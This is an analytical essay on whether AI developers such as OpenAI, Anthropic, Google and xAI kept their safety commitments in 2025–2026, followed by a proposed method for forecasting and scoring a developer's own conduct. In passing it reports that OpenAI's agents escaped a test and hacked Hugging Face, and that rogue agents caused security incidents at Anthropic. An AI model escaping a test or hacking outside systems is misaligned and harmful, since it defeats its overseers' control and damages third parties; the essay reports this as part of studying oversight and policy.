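Several of the other cases come from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classed as "High" in cyberattack ability. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its protections might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and required safeguards against the model's own misconduct only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

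The framework gives OpenAI's reading only limited support. OpenAI mentioned long-range autonomy when describing the risk, but its list of required safeguards doesn't include autonomy as a condition. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure this kind of autonomy. Under its reading, then, whether the safeguards were required depended on an ability it couldn't reliably test for.

Google's case is harder to judge. In its framework, Google promises new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project, the watchdog behind Gallagher's essay, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the old safety tests still applied. Google then said it had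 done additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If Google did the additional tests before releasing Deep Think, it kept its promise to test and was only late in disclosing them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a more precise promise, which makes the breach easier to see. In August 2025 it published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule didn't apply because the model was meant for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. The framework that contained the rule was itself late, since xAI had published only a draft full of placeholders by its February deadline.

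Developers do sometimes publish their safety findings on time. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to releasing its findings with each frontier model, and OpenAI published a safety overview of Astra, its most capable model, on the day of the model's release. Publishing takes little effort once the tests are finished. It is much harder to keep a rule that can block a release, and xAI's rule of this kind lasted a week.

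### OpenAI's promise to halt

The 2025 framework also committed OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model with "Critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI then imposed its strictest security rules on work involving Astra and stopped much of that work until it could comply, but some training and testing continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company restarted its large training run on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. It may still have complied with its framework, because its promise to halt applied only until it set adequate standards. Outsiders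 can't easily tell when it did so.

OpenAI had another reason to pause training besides the framework. In July its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the hack had forced the two-week pause that followed. Such an incident would give a company strong reasons to stop even if it had never promised to.

OpenAI spent money and lost time, but it is hard to measure how much. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of this size, but the delay may have cost far more.

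OpenAI also stood to gain from the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. The company was also preparing to go public, and another hack could have frightened investors. The pause may still have been sincere, but these benefits make it weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without them.

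OpenAI overestimated how well prepared it would be for models near the Critical level of its safety framework. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. When Astra approached the Critical level sixteen months later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did then act with some caution.

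### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

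These conditions are looser than they seem. Once a poorly protected model is available, criminals can use it, so OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little danger. If the rival's safeguards blocked 60% of attempted attacks and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked only 65% and still be more protective than the rival.

OpenAI didn't rely on this clause when it explained why Astra was safe to release, so it has not been tested. The clause makes OpenAI's promise weaker than Anthropic's original one but also more candid, because OpenAI admitted in advance that a rival's conduct might change its own.

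### Restraint that cost something

A list of pledges leaves out cases in which a developer gave something up without having promised to. In the clearest case, a dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

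Anthropic lost a powerful customer by refusing, and the label could also have driven away companies that work with the military. A federal judge ruled in August that the label was unlawful (Voss, 2026, *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*), but Anthropic couldn't have known that when it refused. Anthropic did gain popularity, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days. The refusal may also have pleased its employees and suited its reputation for caution. But a company looking only for good publicity probably wouldn't have started a conflict with its own government.

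Anthropic dropped its promise to pause at almost the same time, partly because it saw little point in stopping alone. It held firm against the Pentagon even though the same argument applied, since OpenAI was ready to step in. This may be because losing a customer is much less painful than stopping work for years, or because Anthropic's leaders thought some uses of their models were wrong even if another company would supply the models instead. Either way, a developer's conduct on one issue is a poor guide to its conduct on another.

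Foxxelabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026) reports that Anthropic also kept the preview version of Claude Mythos private in April 2026 because it might be misused. The model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Five months later, Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5.1 for organizations it had picked, while selling a sister model, Claude Fable 5.1, to the public.

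Anthropic presumably gave up some sales by limiting access to its best hacking model. But it could still charge the organizations it chose, avoid blame for attacks by other users, and benefit from the model's mystique. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities in a similar way that September, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Neither leader loses many customers to the other when both hold back the same abilities, so this restraint cost less once both companies practiced it.

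Anthropic's pause that summer was probably more expensive. After two security incidents in late July, it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Those engineers could otherwise have been improving its products. But like OpenAI, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had recently suffered an alarming failure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

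Some sacrifices would be easier to measure. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a new model's training, and this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the previous model scored 30%, the developer has given up a sixth of the improvement. The commercial loss might still be small, since most customers don't want a model for hacking. A company that publishes its models' weights would also have a practical reason to act during training, because it can't recall the weights if somebody misuses them.

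### Which cases become news

These cases can't show what share of pledges developers keep, because they aren't a random sample. The Midas Project looks for violations, and journalists are more likely to report a broken pledge than a kept one. Suppose developers make 100 pledges, keep 80 and break 20. If journalists report 10% of the kept pledges and 80% of the broken ones, readers will hear about eight kept pledges and sixteen broken ones. Two thirds of the pledges they hear about will be broken, compared with one fifth of all pledges.

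Other biases make developers look better. Companies announce their own restraint, particularly when they want investors or governments to trust them, while skipped tests that stay secret are missing from the public record. Most of the evidence on OpenAI's pause comes from OpenAI.

Coverage also makes developers with precise pledges look worse. Anyone can compare xAI's 50% limit with a test score, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to act responsibly, and a developer that makes no pledges can't break any. OpenAI accounts for four of the ten pledges in the table partly because it publishes detailed rules and attracts a lot of attention, so its number of disputes shouldn't count heavily against it. The White House study avoids much of this problem because it scored every signatory on the same items, though most of them were undemanding.

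### What leaders say about themselves and their rivals

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition.

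Unlike the students with the spilled jigsaw, the people who signed the petition said that the pressure affected their own side too. This counts against the simple view that developers think pressure affects only other people. Many executives evidently didn't find this hard to admit, though we might have expected them to.

The admission is less informative than a forecast, though. Leaders can more easily say that no developer can slow down alone than say which of their own safeguards they would drop if a rival got ahead. The admission can also serve as an excuse, because a company seems less responsible for its conduct when it blames the race. And the petition came after a summer of security failures, so it doesn't show that leaders foresaw the pressure when they made their pledges.

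Developers who are candid about the risks don't necessarily hold back either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep developing AI responsibly at full speed for much longer. He included OpenAI, which had released Astra three days earlier.

People at Anthropic have also been blunt about the danger, but they disagree about their company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He may be right, but he was judging his own company by its intentions, which outsiders can't see.

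Developers also have commercial reasons to call for a slowdown. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they say they want, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company could sincerely want a global slowdown and still oppose a local rule that affects it more than its rivals. But its lobbying is better evidence than a petition of which limits it will accept.

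Much of the argument against slowing down alone depends on forecasts of what competitors will do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments by itself while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Both may be right. But when one developer shows restraint, it gives the others a little evidence against such forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic both showed some restraint in 2026, though neither held back for long enough, or gave up enough, to show that it would let a rival take the lead.

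## How a developer could forecast its own conduct

A developer could better forecast its own conduct by defining exactly what it is predicting, starting from what companies did in similar situations, and letting its leaders adjust that estimate only as far as their evidence justifies. Telling leaders to be realistic would not be enough, because people have mostly kept flattering forecasts of themselves even after learning how others behaved. The evidence for this procedure comes mainly from construction and psychology, so it is uncertain how well it would work for an AI developer.

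### An event that outsiders could check

If leaders predict that they will "act responsibly" when their models become dangerous, nobody can show that they were wrong. It might be more useful for them to forecast what they will do if an independent assessor reports before 30 June 2027 that their new model has failed a biological weapons test, and a rival is already selling a better model. They would give the probability that they will hold their own model back until the assessor confirms that the safeguards work.

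Leaders should make a separate forecast for each level of pressure, since they might keep a promise while ahead but break it after falling behind. Anthropic's current promises to delay depend on how close its competitors are, so anyone forecasting whether it will keep those promises must first decide how to measure the gap.

Public forecasting questions show how much depends on the wording. The prediction-market site Manifold hosted a question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, on whether any of the three would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. Announcements are easy to check, but the rules ignored the pause's length, so a company could have met them by announcing a one-day pause but not by secretly pausing for six months.

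Habryka set rules for how his prediction market on Anthropic's security commitments would resolve if the company changed them. He would count a pause under strictly stronger commitments as a yes. If the changes weren't clearly stronger, he would resolve the market as a no, since the original commitments would then have turned out not to matter much. He and Hubinger would judge the outcome together, and if they disagreed, he would ask five other people in a fixed order. A developer's forecast needs similar rules, or its leaders could rewrite the pledge and then argue that they had never broken it.

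Even a precise forecasting question can exclude an event that seems relevant. FutureSearch forecast whether Anthropic would determine by May 2027 that it had reached the next safety level. Anthropic has since told investors that it met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, but FutureSearch concluded that this didn't settle the question because Anthropic hadn't named a specific model.

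### Starting from past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped develop a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells how each member of the team wrote down how long the work would take, with estimates ranging from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken between seven and ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

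The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought of them when he made his estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blame overly optimistic forecasts on this "inside view", in which people base their predictions on their own plans and scenarios. The outside view starts instead from the outcomes of similar cases. A developer's leaders take the inside view when they predict their conduct from the strength of their convictions, the quality of their safety framework and the people they have hired.

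In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen set of past cases will give a roughly correct answer.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a reference class, a set of similar past projects, and works out how often each outcome occurred. She then places the new project within the range of those outcomes. Flyvbjerg allows her to assume the project will do better than the others only if she has evidence that its managers are significantly better at estimating than their predecessors.

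Consultants first used the method in 2004 to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. This was an attempt to allow for its own optimism, but judging by past rail projects, 25% was too little. The promoter would have needed to add 40%, for a total of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance.

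A developer's reference class would be cases in which a company promised to hold something back and then came under pressure to release it. The cases could come from other AI developers and from other industries. Somebody outside the leadership should choose them before anyone counts how many companies kept their word. Otherwise, leaders may think only of the cases that suit them, such as OpenAI's pause in August 2026 if they want to feel confident. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investments and found that a reference class worked better than a few comparisons the decision-maker already knew.

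### How well reference class forecasting has worked

Britain began requiring the method for major public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that 39 large transport projects approved under the new rules ran over budget by an average of 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. The British government had aimed for a 50% chance that each project would stay within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners used a different method and aimed for 70%, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

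The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the older projects came from a separate study. Park also had to leave out projects that governments cancelled, which may have included some of the worst. Still, the improvement from 38% to 5% is large, and the American figures make it less likely that budgeting had simply improved everywhere.

The method was much better at correcting the average than at predicting individual projects. One British project cost 58% less than its budget and another cost 176% more. Similarly, past cases could show a developer that leaders who say they are 95% sure are probably too confident, but not whether a particular company will keep a particular promise.

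Other studies are less favourable. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting* and found generally positive but mixed results. In Iceland, for example, a researcher saw no clear reason to adopt the method because the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes that reference class forecasting doesn't make cost estimates more accurate. Some critics also think that projects run over budget because they are complex and uncertain, not because their planners are biased.

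The data is the hardest part to transfer to AI. Flyvbjerg had data on 172 completed roads and 46 railways, and he could measure every overrun in money. There are far fewer cases of AI developers coming under pressure to break a pledge, and people disagree about how several of those cases turned out.

### Asking about rivals first

Before leaders predict their own conduct, they should estimate how many of 100 companies would delay if their model failed a safety test while a rival was ahead. Asking about a group rather than one named rival should help leaders keep the pressure in mind. They should then use the estimate as the starting forecast for their own company and justify any departure from it in writing.

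People can rate themselves lower when they are first asked for relevant evidence. Flyvbjerg describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. Other students first had to report their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average rating was 20% lower. They were still overconfident, despite having just recalled some of the best evidence available. The procedure should therefore use the peer forecast as the starting number instead of asking leaders to bear it in mind.

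Peer forecasts can still be badly wrong, as they were in Amsterdam. If the peer forecast differs greatly from the record of past cases, the developer should find out why before using either.

### Forecasts from people with no stake

Dunning also suggests letting someone who knows a little about us make the prediction. He cites research in which US Navy officers' peers predicted early promotions better than the officers' self-ratings did. A developer could ask employees who have no part in release decisions, former employees, or professional forecasters. But current employees may own shares, former employees may hold grudges, and outsiders won't know what the leaders say in private. Collecting their answers separately would help keep them from deferring to the chief executive.

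Outside forecasters have already made predictions about AI developers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous abilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the answer for all three companies was no.

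Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024) asked about a pause before 2026. In early 2025 the 83 forecasters put the chance at 3%, and by October it had fallen to 0.1%. These low forecasts seem to have been right, as neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's known training pauses came until the summer of 2026. But anyone who assumed the chance would stay at about 3% a year would have been surprised when both companies stopped some of their training within weeks of each other. Forecasters can easily be right for a year or two by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

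Like the market on Anthropic's commitments, these questions don't measure whether a developer keeps its promises. A 10% forecast of a pause could mean that the developer's rules will probably never require one, or that the developer would probably ignore the rules if they did.

It would be better to ask whether the developer will delay the model if it fails the test. Traders could bet on this in a prediction market that returns everyone's money if the model passes. The price would then mostly reflect how much traders trust the developer, though a failed test might also coincide with other things that affect its decision. Such markets would probably attract few traders, and a developer that cared about the price could raise it by betting on itself, so it would be sensible to treat the price as one opinion among several.

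### Listing the pressures

Leaders can't reliably improve their forecasts by listing everything that might tempt them to break a pledge, such as a rival releasing a better model or a large customer threatening to leave. In Poon and colleagues' final study, some students rated each item on a list of eight things that could stop them from donating blood, such as being too busy, and eight that could help. These students agreed more strongly that obstacles might affect them, but they didn't lower their forecasts or rely any less on their intentions.

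Leaders could likewise list many risks and still say they are 95% sure. The people who choose the reference class could make better use of the list. If it includes a rival's release and a coming share sale, they can look for past cases in which companies faced similar pressures and count how many kept their commitments.

The list should also cover what leaders will want when the time comes, since people predicted their own conduct in negotiations better after thinking about their likely motives. For example, "We will be afraid that our best researchers will leave for the rival" is closer to why leaders might change their minds than "A rival may release first", which describes an obstacle.

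### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has promised to delay any model that fails a certain safety test. Its leaders think there is a 95% chance they will keep this promise with a rival ahead. An outsider finds ten comparable cases, and in four of them the company kept its pledge.

The obvious estimate is 40%, but ten cases are not many. The forecaster can allow for this by starting with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before she looks at the cases. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary pledge that a company kept and one that a company broke:

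(4 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 42%

The adjustment is small here, but it matters when there are very few cases. If three out of three companies had kept their word, the adjusted estimate would be 80% instead of 100%. In the present case, the true rate is still very uncertain, with a 90% chance, on the same assumption, that it lies between 20% and 65%.

The leaders may know something that the past cases don't show, so the forecaster gives them some weight. If she gives the record a weight of 0.7 and the leaders 0.3, the estimate is

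(0.7 × 42%) + (0.3 × 95%) = 58%

Both the weights and the reference class are matters of judgement. The next table shows how the answer changes if the forecaster chooses differently:

| Reference class | Pledges kept | Estimate from record alone | Record weighted 0.9 | Record weighted 0.7 | Record weighted 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cases with a rival clearly ahead | 1 of 4 | 33% | 40% | 52% | 64% |
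| The ten comparable cases | 4 of 10 | 42% | 47% | 58% | 68% |
| The same ten, minus three pledges that companies withdrew before a test | 4 of 7 | 56% | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| Safety pledges of every kind | 28 of 40 | 69% | 72% | 77% | 82% |

The choice of cases matters about as much as the weights. Leaders who wanted a flattering answer could include every easy pledge, give themselves half the weight and reach 82%. That is the highest estimate in the table, but it is 13 points below the leaders' 95%. They could also raise the estimate by leaving out pledges that companies withdrew before a test, although withdrawing a pledge is one of the main ways to avoid keeping it. The developer should therefore choose the cases and weights before anyone knows what estimate they will produce.

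Cantarelli and colleagues describe the same trade-off in construction. In a study of 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate when the past projects shared more features with the new one, but less reliable because fewer projects qualified. Four closely matched cases may be more relevant than forty loosely related ones, but one different outcome among the four would change the estimate by 17 points.

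Even a weight of 0.3 for the leaders assumes that their confidence is quite informative. Suppose that five of 12 developers will keep the pledge, which matches the 42% estimate, and that leaders claim a 95% chance of keeping it at 90% of those five and 80% of the other seven. On average, 4.5 developers that will keep the pledge and 5.6 that won't would then have leaders who make this claim. Hearing it should raise the estimate only to 4.5 / (4.5 + 5.6), or 45%. To justify an estimate of 58%, leaders who will keep the pledge would have to be almost twice as likely to claim 95% as leaders who won't.

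A leader's forecast deserves substantial weight only if leaders at less reliable companies would give lower ones. If everyone in the industry claims 95%, the claim is almost no evidence of a particular company's reliability, even if it is sincere. Combining a leader's forecast with one based on past cases can still be worthwhile. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study in which a forecast based on both past cases and a model of the particular project had a smaller error than a forecast based on either alone, though the study used simulated decisions.

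### Holding out more than once

The 58% chance applies to a single failed test, but a developer that keeps building more powerful models may face the same choice many times. If it has a 90% chance of holding out on each of ten independent occasions, its chance of holding out on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need about a 99% chance each time. At 58%, it would have about a one-in-five chance of keeping its word three times in a row.

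The occasions probably aren't independent. Some developers may be more reliable than others, in which case a developer that holds out once is more likely to hold out again. If half of all developers have a 99% chance of holding out each time and the other half have an 81% chance, the average is still 90%. But the chance that a randomly chosen developer holds out all ten times rises from 35% to 51%, because the more reliable half usually will.

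Pressure can also change from one occasion to the next. A developer that delays one model may have less money and a smaller lead when the next test fails. But each delay could also make the next one easier, as staff and investors come to expect delays. Leaders should therefore forecast the developer's conduct over the whole period covered by their pledge as well as on the next occasion, especially if one failure could cause a catastrophe.

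### Few precedents and unusual developers

Advanced AI may be unprecedented, but companies often have to choose between a promise and a large amount of money, so past cases still apply. Flyvbjerg admits that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, but he points out that many projects are new only to the people running them, and that these projects benefit most from the outside view. A lack of precedents makes every forecast less certain, including the leaders' own 95%. If the best available reference class is poor, the developer should use several and report the range of answers.

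Some developers probably are more reliable than average, and the method can account for this. Suppose the developer in the example has kept three comparable pledges under pressure and broken none. If each of these counts as much as a case from another company, the estimate from the record rises from 42% to (5 + 3) / (12 + 3), or 53%. That may give the developer's own history too little weight, since it should predict the developer's conduct better than other companies' histories do. If the industry's whole record counts as only two cases, the estimate rises to 77%.

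The more companies differ from one another, the more weight a developer's own record should have in its forecast. But the record has to consist of decisions comparable to the one being forecast. Three delays that hardly affected sales wouldn't show what the developer would do if it stood to lose its lead. Sincere concern about safety would justify a higher estimate of the developer's chance of keeping its pledges only if companies with more sincere leaders had kept theirs more often.

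### When a forecast does harm

An honest forecast can give a company an excuse to break its pledge. If a board hears that there is a 58% chance that the company will keep the pledge, an executive who wants to break it can say that everyone expected this. Flyvbjerg warns of a similar problem in construction, where contractors may spend the extra money that planners set aside for overruns simply because it is there. Cautious forecasts can also lead people to abandon good plans. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that reference class forecasting would have prevented some bad dams but also ruled out some good ones.

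A developer that learns it has only a 58% chance of keeping a pledge could drop the pledge, but that might make it less careful. It would do better to keep the pledge and treat the low figure as a reason to change how it makes the decision the pledge covers. It could agree beforehand to make that change whenever the forecast is under, say, 90%, because an accurate forecast may not otherwise improve its conduct.

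Writing the number down also carries legal and commercial risks. The State of AI points out that a company can be liable for what it tells investors about risks in a share prospectus. A private forecast of 58% could be awkward evidence if the company had told investors that it would certainly delay a dangerous model, so lawyers may advise leaders not to make such forecasts. But without a forecast, the company could still mislead investors and would be less likely to notice.

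If the forecast became public, customers and recruits might prefer a rival that still claimed to be certain. Rivals might also stop believing the pledge and have less reason to slow down themselves. Flyvbjerg describes the same problem among cities competing for government money to build railways. A city that honestly predicts high costs will lose the money to one that understates them, so no city wants to be the only honest one. He expects reference class forecasting to achieve little in such cases unless independent bodies review the forecasts and people who repeatedly mislead those bodies face penalties.

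Kahneman is more optimistic, and told Park that the method can also correct deliberate exaggeration as long as independent agencies do the checking. Britain's results give him some support, because its planners had strong reasons to understate costs and their budgets still became more accurate. But the British government controlled the funding, so it could require every applicant to adjust its estimates. AI developers don't depend on a single funder, so an honest developer would need a regulator, or an agreement with its rivals, to make the others publish comparable forecasts.

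## Scoring forecasts and depending on them less

A developer that writes down a forecast of its own conduct can later check how accurate it was. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

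### How the two forecasts would score

In the example of the failed safety test, the developer's leaders put the chance of a delay at 95%, while a forecaster who gave more weight to past cases put it at 58%. They would score as follows:

| Outcome | Leaders (95%) | Forecaster (58%) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer delays | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.58 − 1)² = 0.18 |
| The developer doesn't delay | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.90 | (0.58 − 0)² = 0.34 |

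The leaders score about 0.17 better than the forecaster if the developer delays, but about 0.57 worse if it doesn't. They therefore do better on average only if the true chance of a delay is above about 76%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. If the true chance is 58%, the forecaster would average 0.24 and the leaders 0.38, which is worse than they would have done by saying 50% every time.

A single score means very little, though. Even if the true chance is 58%, the developer will probably delay the first time, and the leaders will look like the better forecasters. The next table gives the chance that they still have the better average score after several independent occasions:

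| Forecasts scored | If the true chance is 58% | If the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 30% | 53% |
| 10 | 14% | 38% |
| 20 | 3% | 24% |

If the leaders are badly overconfident, twenty forecasts are enough to show it. It would take roughly 140 forecasts to bring their chance of winning by luck below 5% if the true chance is 70%.

A developer is unlikely to fail 140 safety tests while a rival is ahead, and a forecast of what it would do after a failed test can't be scored if the model passes. Leaders would therefore have to practise on smaller predictions, such as whether a security upgrade will be ready on time or whether every planned test will finish before a release. A developer could make dozens of these a year, which would soon show whether events its leaders call 95% likely happen about 95% of the time. But leaders who are realistic about deadlines may still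 overrate their willingness to lose money.

The scoring should also be hard to game. A developer can get an excellent average by predicting things that are almost certain, so it should compare its score with an outsider's on the same questions. It should also count a withdrawn pledge as a broken one. Otherwise it could avoid a bad score by dropping a pledge before it is tested, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

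### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic already publishes some goals that it could score this way. Since February 2026 its policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety improvements. Anthropic calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets and has promised to grade its progress openly. One goal is to find flaws in its own systems more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour.

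The goals don't come with probabilities, but Anthropic could easily add them. Suppose it gave itself an 80% chance of meeting each of five goals by a certain date and met three. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, would be ((3 × 0.04) + (2 × 0.64)) / 5 = 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% for all five. With only five goals, that could be bad luck, but similar results over several roadmaps would be harder to explain that way.

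Some goals would be hard to score. If Anthropic claimed to have taken "a number of systematic measures" to make Claude behave well, outsiders couldn't easily dispute it. Anthropic also grades itself and can change the goals. It says it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it can't reach them, and it keeps old roadmaps online, so readers can at least see what it changed.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

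Anthropic's policy also requires a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover missed goals, safeguards that differed from the company's earlier descriptions, and decisions to use powerful new models internally. This gives outsiders part of the record they need to check a company's forecasts of its own conduct.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is the most detailed so far. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best released model and that it didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to have been sceptical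 of these reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it didn't have to.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Leaders can still use a rival as an excuse, but they have to persuade more people.

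Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, though Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't done so for the August report. Under the policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are reasonable.

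### Anthropic's estimate and METR's

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports without waiting for these conditions to apply. It disagrees with the company mainly about how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This question is about the company's present situation, not its future conduct, but Anthropic's leaders have a similar reason to prefer a convenient answer, because the answer can create new duties for the company.

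In its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

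By August, Anthropic had better data. In its public report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can make it safe. The company added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

METR also read the private version. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less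 than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it hid how close the call was. Someone who read only "not yet" might have put the chance of a doubling at 10%, while a reader of the private version might have said 40%. If Anthropic had published a probability, readers would have known how unsure the company was, and METR could have scored the forecast.

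METR also made its own estimate, for October. The two estimates are close, but they measure slightly different things:

| | Anthropic's August report | METR's November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the pace of AI progress doubled compared with the pace before AI helped? | How fast are Anthropic's models improving at well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? |
| Models | Those Anthropic had in July | Those up to October, including unreleased ones |
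| Answer | Just under 2 times | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

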